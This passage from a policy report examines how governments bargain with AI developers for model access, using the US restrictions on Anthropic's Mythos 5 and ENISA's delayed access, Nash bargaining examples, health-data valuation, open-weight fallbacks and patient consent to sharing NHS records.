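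Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may have played a part. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. But the administration soon restricted OpenAI too, so the quarrel can't explain the whole policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to partners they had approved. OpenAI received this request before its launch, whereas Anthropic had received an order after its own. OpenAI agreed, and the government cleared a general release on 8 July.

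### American organisations first

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), his letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an attached list. Foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed companies and agencies could also use it. A French engineer at an approved company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though the French government could not.

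Four days later the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, so lifting the controls did not restore ENISA's place. The department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out.

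### How the US government gets models before release

The US government usually sees new AI models early because the companies agree to show them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Claims Journal. Its latest agreements, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, also cover testing after release and related research (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

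No statute had established the centre when it announced these agreements. Companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The June order showed what such a step could look like. AISI does similar tests, also by agreement, but Britain has no comparable power to stop an American company from serving its customers.

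The United States has this power because the companies, most of their senior staff and much of their computing equipment are within its jurisdiction. Export law lets it treat access to a model as an export, even when the foreign user is in California. Other governments also have little to retaliate with. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate.

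President Trump had begun to formalise the arrangement on 2 June, ten days before the Mythos order, with an executive order asking developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. An earlier version had reportedly asked for 90 days, which officials shortened after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The executive order also asked for a framework in which companies would work with the government "to select trusted partners" for early access, as *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports.

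In July the government went further, according to CNBC's sources, with a new programme called Gold Eagle, under which Anthropic and OpenAI need official approval for their lists of early users. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. When the government had earlier restricted GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

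The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues with good reason that government approval of releases has become established practice. A developer may legally be free to refuse a request, but since June it has known that the Commerce Department can turn off a model the same evening.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the system works. In August officials invited leading developers to review a draft of the framework, but only participating companies may see the final text, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The White House left out open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). As of 13 October, the government had not published the framework, and it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models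 with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and more than three months after it offered access. ENISA may use the model only for defence. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had just released to American organisations.

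The EU's new enforcement powers had taken effect on 2 August, but the Commission has not said whether they made a difference, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The powers may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but they could not have overcome an American ban, because the AI Act applies to developers, not to the US Commerce Department.

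OpenAI gave access much sooner. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about the model's hacking abilities, and ENISA had it within about a week. Even among developers with the same home government, a developer's willingness to share affects how long a foreign government waits.

Britain, which had been ahead of the EU in April, was also without Mythos 5.1. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Stan reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked AISI to wait for American tests. A senior official said American policy was to test "every new frontier model" at home first. AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra days before the news about Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped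 UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, or officials were not applying the policy consistently.

Access widened again in October, when Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access and let other security professionals apply. That month the United States also dropped its request about AISI, which in December was still testing models before release.

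### Did anyone offer data?

Public accounts of the EU's negotiations with Anthropic mention one question about data. In *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, Dubois and Murgia (2026) reported for the *Financial Times* that the two sides had to decide how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems while European bodies used Mythos. A model that looks for security flaws has to read a system's code and sometimes probe the running system. Unless the two sides limited what Anthropic could see or keep, the company might learn where European defences were weak.

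This would be very sensitive usage data, but sharing it is different from offering Anthropic hospital records or tax files. It would also be a by-product of using the model, and the reports do not suggest that Anthropic asked for it as payment. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the talks were about guaranteeing "secure access" on the European side. The Commission did not reveal in its September statement what the two sides had agreed.

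Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A ministry using Fable would presumably leave a month of its prompts with the company. The rule applied to customers generally, though, and accepting it did not get anyone the model sooner.

Britain could offer AISI's skill at testing. The EU offered cooperation and could threaten to use its new powers. The United Arab Emirates, which wanted "trusted partners" to have a say, proposed that allies apply similar standards for controlling the technology. In late June, the EU and several European governments also joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other materials for AI. Axios treats this as part of a more transactional American approach to alliances, but there is no evidence that joining got the Europeans access to Mythos any sooner. Regnier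 said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in its talks with Washington on technology.

### American security and European dependence

The administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse the models. It also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, and it wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models abroad. These are serious reasons to limit a model that finds flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic had limited Mythos for similar reasons, but a small group of unauthorised users still got into the preview on launch day.

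The case for withdrawing Fable 5 was weaker, at least on the public evidence. Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards, and the government published nothing to rebut Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. Semafor reported that Amazon and other companies had warned officials about jailbreaks, so the government may have known more than it told Anthropic.

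Shutting out allies also weakens security. European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, and a European team that finds and reports a flaw can protect users everywhere. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that keeping models from allied governments and safety institutes leaves everyone less prepared for a shared crisis. A short delay while American agencies fix their own systems would be easier to defend than the three months ENISA waited, though Anthropic's negotiations with the EU account for some of that time.

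European critics objected most to having no say. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was not truly independent as long as the US government could choose which models Europeans saw. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent weeks petitioning a private company for access to a model that threatened Europe's own infrastructure, and that the United States had then blocked access overnight for those still waiting.

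The United States has some reason to use its veto sparingly. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey compares frontier AI to satellite navigation. The risk that the United States would deny others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, and the paper warns that unexplained restrictions on AI could lead even allies to build costly duplicates. But a European competitor to Mythos, like a satellite system, would take years to launch. Until then, the threat of building one gives Europe little influence over who can use the next model.

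### What Anthropic could promise

Anthropic made ENISA an offer at the end of May that it could not legally fulfil two weeks later because of an order from its home government. Nothing suggests that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It publicly objected to the order and worked to restore access, but it could not guarantee access that the government had the power to forbid.

Suppose the EU had traded a large set of de-identified health records for its place in Project Glasswing. Anthropic could have copied the records on the first day and begun training on them. When the directive arrived, the EU would have lost access to Mythos, and the records would still have been in California. A bigger dataset would not have helped, because it would have gone to Anthropic, not the Commerce Department.

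A government in that position has to negotiate with Washington as well as with the company, as Britain did over AISI in the autumn. An American assurance is not a guarantee either, since the White House made its request about AISI despite the two countries' technology agreement.

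## How much bargaining power data gives a government

Data helps a government bargain only if the company would have trouble replacing it. The table compares the seven cases. Its last two columns estimate what each side could have done without a deal, since the parties did not publish their fallback plans.

| Case | Data given | Access received | Written link | Supplier's outside option | Government's outside option |
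|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland and deCODE | A licence to collect the population's medical records, never used | Free statistics and the database software, never delivered | Yes | Volunteers' DNA and health data | Leave the records with hospitals |
| English hospitals, DeepMind and Sensyne | Patient records and eye scans | A phone app, a promise of free software, and company shares | Unclear at the Royal Free, yes elsewhere | Other hospitals | Other software suppliers |
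| Israel and Pfizer | Weekly infection and vaccination statistics | Fast vaccine deliveries | Loose | Study another country slightly later | Buy without sharing data, perhaps later |
| African governments and the United States | Logins to health data systems and, in many deals, disease samples | Health aid and weak promises of priority | Yes | Less warning of outbreaks | Often the loss of HIV funding |
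| Britain and three AI developers | No dataset promised | Early testing of models and vague priority for science tools | No | Open British data and other testers | Wait for general release |
| Estonia, Rwanda and Australia | Pupils' chats (Estonia), unknown (Rwanda), none (Australia) | Adapted ChatGPT, Claude subscriptions and credits, statistics on Claude use | None published | Users in other countries | Standard products |
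| The EU and Claude Mythos | None known | Mythos 5, three months late | No | American customers | OpenAI's models |

African governments accepted some of the harshest terms in this report, and many of them faced the worst alternative, which was losing the money for their patients' HIV drugs.

### A worked example

Economists often analyse negotiations with a model devised by the mathematician John Nash. It starts from each side's outside option, which is what that side would get without a deal. A deal makes sense only if it gives the two sides more in total than their outside options would, and the difference is the gain from the deal. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the two sides can also pay each other money, this outcome splits the total gain equally.

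Suppose a developer wants a state's hospital records, and the state wants early access to the developer's best model. The numbers here are invented and could be in millions of dollars. The records are worth 100 to the developer, and serving the state would cost it 10, so the developer would gain 90 from the exchange. Access is worth 300 to the state, but sharing the records would mean a loss of privacy valued at 20, so the state would gain 280. Their combined gain would be 370.

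If the talks fail, the developer can get 20 from other records and the state can get 200 from another model, or 220 in total. The exchange alone would give the developer 90 and the state 280, or 370 in total. The deal therefore creates a gain of 150, and each side should end up 75 above its outside option, with 95 for the developer and 275 for the state. To reach that split, the state pays the developer 5 on top of its data.

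| Situation | Developer's outside option | State's outside option | Gain from the deal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have alternatives | 20 | 200 | 150 | State pays 5 |
| Nobody else has such records | 0 | 200 | 170 | Developer pays 5 |
| The state can get no other model | 20 | 0 | 350 | State pays 105 |

The state's payment is ½ × [(280 − state's outside option) − (90 − developer's outside option)]. If the result is negative, the developer pays the state.

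The payment changes by half of any change in an outside option. A state with no other model pays 100 more, while a state with irreplaceable records pays only 10 less, because the developer's other records were worth just 20. To get back to paying 5, a state with no other model would need records worth 300 to the developer, three times as much as before.

The model also shows why a ministry should count the privacy cost even though patients bear it. A ministry that ignored this cost would value the exchange at 300 and agree to pay 15. The state and its patients together would then end up with 265 instead of 275.

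An equal split of the gain assumes that both sides know what the deal is worth to each of them and can wait equally long for an agreement. Real negotiations often don't meet these conditions. For example, a government that urgently needs HIV drugs will probably accept less than half the gain.

### What public data adds to AI models

A lot of government data has no bargaining value because developers already have it. Most of the data used to train the most capable models is public, according to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), a proposal for countries outside the United States and China to build AI together. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well AI models answer questions about British public services, cites experimental evidence that GOV.UK is an important part of their training data. But developers can copy the site's pages under the same reuse policy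 that allowed 2,781 of them to be copied for the benchmark.

Hospital records are harder to get, and there is good evidence that they improve specialised medical models. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) describes models of different sizes trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital patients. Larger models were better at predicting deaths in intensive care and readmissions within 30 days, but the improvement levelled off beyond 28 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because there was not enough patient data.

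Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, had far more. The team, mostly from the hospital-software company Epic and from Microsoft, trained models called Comet on the records of 118 million American patients. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and trained the models to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, Comet generates many possible futures for that patient and counts how many include one.

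The largest Comet model had 1 billion parameters, and the predictions were still improving at that size. Across 78 tasks it generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though it did worse at predicting heart attacks and strokes in patients treated for high cholesterol.

Neither study tested a general-purpose model, so the studies do not show how much Anthropic or OpenAI would gain from the same records. A developer that wanted to sell a medical product would have an obvious use for them, but one that mainly wanted a better programming assistant would not.

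Usage data may matter more to developers of general-purpose models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A ministry would add only a small amount, but a tax inspector who corrects a model's answer gives the developer expert feedback it would otherwise have to buy. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that Mercor, which pays specialists to create training data, has annual revenue of about $450 million.

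### Where else a company could get the data

Comet's training data came from Cosmos, a private collection of de-identified records on more than 300 million patients, over five times the population of England. A developer can't buy a copy, because only health systems that contribute records may use Cosmos. Still, Microsoft researchers worked on Comet without any national government trading them its citizens' records.

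Companies can also approach hospitals one at a time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced tools that let health organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). Connecting records to ChatGPT is different from letting OpenAI train on them, but it lets the company work with hospitals without a national agreement.

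Other governments could also supply data. In a 2018 debate, a British parliamentarian warned that the UK was falling behind (Parallel Parliament, 2018). At the time, Israel was about to invest 1 billion shekels (about £231 million) in making its population's health data available.

Britain's advantage is that the NHS covers nearly everyone from birth to death, including people who rarely go to hospital. But its national data is limited in detail. Researchers trained an AI model called Foresight on de-identified NHS data from 57 million people to predict their future health. Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, called the data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). It lacked clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans, which Dobson hoped to add.

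NHS England then paused the project. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that representatives of family doctors had objected that nobody told them about this use of data collected for COVID-19 research. Foresight was a university project inside the NHS's own secure platform. A minister who offered the same records to an American company could expect much stronger opposition, and a company that expected the deal to collapse would offer less for it.

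### What data sells for

Private sales give some idea of what AI developers will pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list deals in which OpenAI agreed to pay the publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years and Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year. HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 each. Most licences are non-exclusive, and public datasets hold prices down by giving buyers a free alternative.

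Private companies also barter data for AI. News Corp took part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's models, but unlike most of the governments in these cases, it also got a large sum in cash.

These sums are small beside what developers spend on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than 3,000 times the minimum value of the News Corp deal. A developer could therefore easily afford to pay a government well for records it needed, but it would lose little by turning down a dataset of ordinary value.

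Buyers have another reason to offer little. A developer cannot tell how good a dataset is without examining it, but once it has a copy to examine, it already has the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the "verification paradox". A government can reduce the problem by letting the developer test a sample on a secure platform, where it cannot take the records away.

The best-known attempt to price a government's records is *Realising the value of health care data*, a 2019 report by the consultancy EY. It estimated that a cleaned and linked NHS dataset could be worth up to £5 billion a year and bring patients another £4.6 billion a year in benefits. EY also estimated the market value of the 55 million records the NHS already held at "several billion pounds", based on sales of patient data and the prices of companies that owned such data. EY's *How we can place a value on health care data*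 gives a typical value of less than £100 for an ordinary record, or £1,000 to £5,000 for one combined with genetic and other detailed information.

EY said that cleaning and linking the records would cost a lot, and that it needed more research to work out how much. Company valuations were also an unreliable guide. Sensyne Health welcomed the estimate (Sensyne Health, 2019), but less than three years later its shares had lost nearly all their value.

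The £5 billion also looks high compared with the market for AI data. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate of $3.59 billion for all AI training datasets sold worldwide in 2025. EY also counted other uses, such as developing drugs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But if the NHS earned £5 billion a year from AI developers alone, it would be earning more than that whole market.

Larger estimates usually include benefits that a developer could not capture and so would not pay for. Johnson and Refsum (2025), in *Governing in the Age of AI*, project benefits of up to £13 billion a year from a fully developed National Data Library in Britain. Most of that would go to the public and the wider economy, for example through better services and research. A state may therefore gain more by using its records well than by trading them.

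### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that dislikes a developer's terms can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The value of this outside option depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The developers of closed models may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

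The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer in practice. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how it will perform on a ministry's own work.

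In the worked example, suppose an open-weight model were worth 260 to the state after paying for the computers to run it. The developer would then have to pay the state 25, whereas before the state paid the developer 5. For ordinary office work, it seems plausible that an open-weight model would be worth nearly as much as the best model, since tasks such as writing letters about housing benefit rarely need the latest one. It would be worth much less for finding security flaws, because attackers may already have something better.

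Kimi K3.1 Pro's low price strengthens a government's fallback. Even when bought as an online service, the model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Some officials have already run models themselves. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes a data scientist's experience of doing so at Britain's Department for Business and Trade.

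The fallback still depends on foreign companies and on computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it had run out of capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. Releasing the weights lets others host the model, but a government without spare chips would face the same shortage. Some governments will also reject Chinese models on security grounds, which leaves them with the six-month lag. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models once other countries relied on them. A government could keep the versions it had downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind.

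### What else governments can offer or threaten

Data is only part of a government's bargaining power. A government is also a large customer that usually pays its bills, and it can choose between rival sellers. The EU benefited from this competition when OpenAI shared its own cybersecurity model while Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos.

A health service can also offer a company good publicity. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes AI companies turning to medicine to improve their image while people blame them for high electricity bills. DeepMind got similar publicity from the Royal Free, along with a place to test its products.

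Governments also have bargaining power because they write the rules. A company that wants to sell in the EU has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission, whether or not the Commission has data to offer. Some countries also make things that AI developers need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American technology depends on chipmaking machines, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It advises against threatening to withhold them, because the same countries depend on American processors and models.

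In early 2026, Britain's Government Digital Service surveyed businesses and researchers about the public-sector data they needed, according to techUK. The answers should help the government decide which datasets to prepare first. They could also help a negotiator, who would otherwise have to guess what the data is worth to the other side.

### Why many governments are still weak

Having several sellers to choose from gives a government less bargaining power if another government can stop them all from selling. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* notes that the developers of the most capable models are all in one or two countries. A ministry can use OpenAI's offer to get a lower price from Anthropic, but the US government can block both companies from selling to it.

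Leicht separates this risk of being cut off from two milder ones. A supplier may raise its prices, which a rival's offer can prevent, or it may run short of computing power and serve more important customers first. A ministry can't stockpile AI as it could oil, so a shortage would affect it immediately. A shortage also strengthens the developer's bargaining position, since other customers will pay for any capacity the ministry does not use.

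Small countries have less to offer as customers, and many lack a large dataset that a company couldn't get elsewhere. In a larger country, bargaining power may be divided. Each English hospital trust could sign its own deal, so DeepMind never had to negotiate with the NHS as a whole. Ministers also often want something to announce, and a company that knows this can hold out for better terms.

Even the US government can end up negotiating with a single supplier. Its health department had been getting Claude through Anthropic's government-wide $1 deal, which expired on 31 October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, reports that the department intended to give Anthropic a new contract without competition so that staff could keep using Claude.

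### Would it help to bargain together?

Governments could pool their data, their purchases or their fallback models. In the worked example, suppose the developer's outside option of 20 came from a neighbouring state's records. If neither state would deal without the other, the developer's outside option would fall to 0, and the first state could expect to receive 5 instead of paying 5. A shared fallback model could be worth far more. If it raised a state's outside option from 0 to 200, that state would save 100.

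Cosmos shows that pooling records can work. Its 310 health systems have built a collection that none of them could have built alone, and only contributors may use the results. Governments could set up a similar pool without sending their records abroad. Brookings describes federated training for factory data, in which companies improve a shared model while the raw data stays at each plant. The same method could let hospitals in several countries train a medical model together.

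Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others commit to buying from one another's suppliers. Joint orders would give new companies enough customers to survive and produce data on how their products perform. Brookings also suggests buying chips together and keeping open-weight models ready in case a supplier cuts off access.

Building a competitor to the best American models would cost much more. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries other than the United States and China are very unlikely to build one. Tom Reed reports that Leicht has also proposed that allied democracies try together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* is more optimistic about computing power, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. Brookings thinks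 even a narrower effort, aimed at robots and industry, would need several hundred billion dollars, far more than European and national programmes can now provide.

Washington might also object. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which tells countries they cannot combine Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could cover a buyers' club of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had sent the letter.

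*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, describes the opposite strategy, in which a country commits fully to the United States or China in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. This would be quicker than building a coalition, but the country would give up its best outside option, and the Mythos order of June 2026 gives it reason to doubt the guarantee.

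A coalition is also easy to break up. If ten countries agree to hold out for better terms, the developer can offer one of them early access if it leaves, which is valuable because the other nine would have to wait. When the EU bought vaccines jointly, its members reportedly paid less per dose than Israel but vaccinated later, though partly because authorisation was slower. A joint AI deal would probably do more to lower the price than to speed up access, since all the members would normally get the model at the same time.

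## Whose consent counts

A government that trades its citizens' records must also decide who can consent to the trade. Iceland's parliament presumed that patients consented unless they objected, the Royal Free relied on implied consent, and a Kenyan court voided a deal because the public had no proper say in it.

British public bodies rarely need each person's consent to use personal data, so the dispute is mostly about who ought to decide. Data-protection law accepts other grounds, including a task that the law gives to a public body, and the rules on medical confidentiality also have exceptions. During the pandemic, Public Health England collected data on hospital patients with COVID-19 "without explicit patient permission", according to *Trends in risks of severe events and lengths of stay for COVID-19* (2021).

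### The case for deciding collectively

Medical research can help everyone, including people who never agreed to take part, and adding one person's record to a database of millions puts that person at little extra risk. Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), told a parliamentary committee that emergency access to linked records had clearly helped during the pandemic. Sudlow argued that similar access could help to prevent and treat heart disease, cancer and dementia. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, quotes this argument and strongly criticises it.

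Collective decisions also avoid the bias that opt-outs can cause. Chris Tomlinson of University College London says national data lets a model learn about minority groups and rare diseases, which research often leaves out (pharmaphorum, *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*).

Even a few opt-outs can skew a database if people with a particular condition opt out more often than others. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have an illness they are ashamed of. Half of them opt out, along with 2% of everyone else. Only 248 people have left the database, about 2.5% of the town, but the illness now appears to affect 0.5% of people instead of 1%. Researchers can often correct for missing age groups or districts because they know how many people are in each, but they can't easily do so for a diagnosis that people are hiding.

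Shared benefit justifies sharing data only if people do share the benefit. Staunton and Mascalzoni (2021), in *Solidarity, trust and the governance of data sharing*, describe solidarity as a willingness to accept burdens to help others. They argue that people gave up data on this basis during the pandemic, but that national and commercial interests then determined who got the vaccines. Some countries that had hosted vaccine trials struggled to buy doses. Staunton and Mascalzoni want legally enforceable agreements that make access to data in an emergency depend on fair access to the results. Israel's deal with Pfizer would only partly meet that condition, since the findings were published for everyone but Israelis got their doses first.

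### The case for asking each person

Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of GPs, said patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for" (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). Patients who lose that trust may tell their doctor less, which would harm their own care and leave gaps in the records that researchers want.

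A second argument is that a mistaken decision to share records is hard to undo, because nobody can reliably recall the copies. The risk is also partly shared, because one leak can expose everyone in the database.

People also can't foresee how their data will later be used. A patient who accepted in 2020 that family doctors' records would help to fight COVID-19 had little reason to expect that someone would train a generative AI model on those records. Individual consent only partly solves this, since a person who signs a form broad enough to cover future inventions learns very little from it. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential argues for using only the data of people who want it used.

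### Parliaments, ministers, committees and courts

If somebody has to decide for everyone, an elected parliament has the best claim, because it debates in public and voters can replace it. But it can't examine every project, so it usually sets rules and leaves individual decisions to others.

A minister can decide quickly, but may also want the technology and would then be judging their own deal. An ethics committee can be independent and can read the details of a study, but nobody elected it, and it normally considers the risks to patients rather than whether the country is getting a fair return. Courts tend to get involved last, after somebody has sued, and they can rule only on whether the deal was lawful.

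In February 2026, England's health secretary directed NHS England to share GP records with other health research. NHS England had collected these records for COVID-19 purposes only. According to *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026), a study can get records only for participants who have given explicit consent, or who lack the capacity to decide and can legally be included. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were the first three to seek approval. NHS England audited how they obtained consent, and a group that included the National Data Guardian and representatives of doctors' organisations was satisfied with the checks.

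In a letter sent before the direction appeared, medConfidential (2025) accused the government of breaking its "pandemic only" promise and complained that patients would not be told. Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reports that doctors' representatives also feared a loss of trust. The direction changes the data's original purpose, but it affects only people who joined one of the approved studies, so it is much narrower than a trade in the whole population's records would be.

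### Does removing names remove the need for consent?

In August 2016, Australia's health department published de-identified billing records for about 2.9 million people, or 10% of the population. The following year, Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne showed in *Health Data in an Open World* that they could identify individual patients without breaking any encryption, by matching the records to known facts such as a year of birth and a medical procedure. Making the data less precise would have protected patients better but made it less useful.

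English records have the same weakness. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) gives the example of a woman with three children. NHS England removes her name, address, date of birth and NHS number but leaves the dates of her maternity care, and that combination of dates is almost certainly unique. Anyone who knows her children's birthdays could find her record and read every other diagnosis in it. medConfidential did not test this on real data, but the Australian result makes it easy to believe. *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction* (2021), a study by official researchers, also gives possible re-identification as a reason for not publishing its anonymised data.

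Removing people's names does not take their data outside data protection law. Under the ICO's guidance, which medConfidential quotes, data remains personal when names are replaced with codes, and anonymising data is itself a use of it. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) describes a Court of Appeal ruling that the test is whether the organisation holding the data can identify people, even if a hacker who steals the data cannot.

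Aggregate data protects individuals better, but it can still harm the group. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University from 1990 for research they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples.

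Removing names would not have prevented that harm, because the findings were about the tribe. Opting out would not have helped much either, because if a study links an ethnic group to a mental illness, employers can hold that against members who never gave a sample. This is a reason to seek consent from a group's representatives as well as its members, particularly when a company will choose the research questions later.

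### Consent when the alternative is losing treatment

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be. On this view, Pfizer did not coerce Israel. The company did not owe Israel early doses, and if Israel had refused, it would have waited like other countries. Individual Israelis also did not have to accept the data agreement to get vaccinated.

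The American health agreements in Africa are harder to defend, because patients were already taking HIV drugs that the United States paid for. A donor that has started people on lifelong treatment arguably owes them at least enough time to find another source, even if, as American officials can argue, aid is a gift that the giver may stop. Threatening to stop sooner looks more like coercion than offering something new would.

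Governments, not individual patients, agreed to these terms. Asking each patient would not have made consent much freer if the clinic could turn away anyone who refused. European data-protection law does not regard consent as free when a person will suffer for withholding it. Uganda's emergency exception for sensitive personal data has this problem because it depends on patients' consent, and someone being treated for Ebola will find it hard to refuse the people treating them. Clinics can reduce the pressure by treating patients whether or not they agree to share data, and by asking after treatment when possible.

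Terms can also be unfair when consent is free. A country may sensibly accept a poor deal because it is better than none, which is why Staunton and Mascalzoni's demand for a fair return still matters.

### The 2021 opt-outs

In May 2021 the NHS in England announced that it would collect GP records from across the country for planning and research, and that outside organisations, including companies, could apply to use them. Patients had about six weeks to opt out. In June alone more than a million people, roughly 2% of the population, registered a national opt-out.

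The government delayed the programme until September, then postponed it indefinitely. Ministers promised it would not restart until the NHS could delete the records of people who opted out after their data had been uploaded. It never restarted in that form, and medConfidential calls it cancelled.

A million opt-outs in a month suggests that many people cared once they heard about the plan. An opt-out system records the other 98% as willing, although only some of them had no objection and others had probably never heard of the plan.

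Surveys find more support for sharing data with companies than the opt-outs might suggest, though it comes with conditions. In *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), Ipsos MORI's survey of about 2,000 British adults for the Wellcome Trust, 61% said they would rather share health data with companies than lose the benefits of the companies' research. But 17% would not let companies have the data under any circumstances. The survey predates the 2021 opt-outs and generative AI, so opinion may have shifted. *Foundations of Fairness* (2020), from the group Understanding Patient Data, found that about three-quarters of people wanted the public to be involved in decisions about how the NHS uses its data, which none of the hospital deals with DeepMind offered.

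### Foresight

Foresight, an AI model trained on NHS records to predict patients' future health, faced problems over permission to use them, even though its security was tight. An earlier version used records from London hospitals. According to the 2022 paper *Foresight*, one of the NHS trusts had an ethics committee's approval for its database, let service users manage the rules on access, and allowed patients to opt out.

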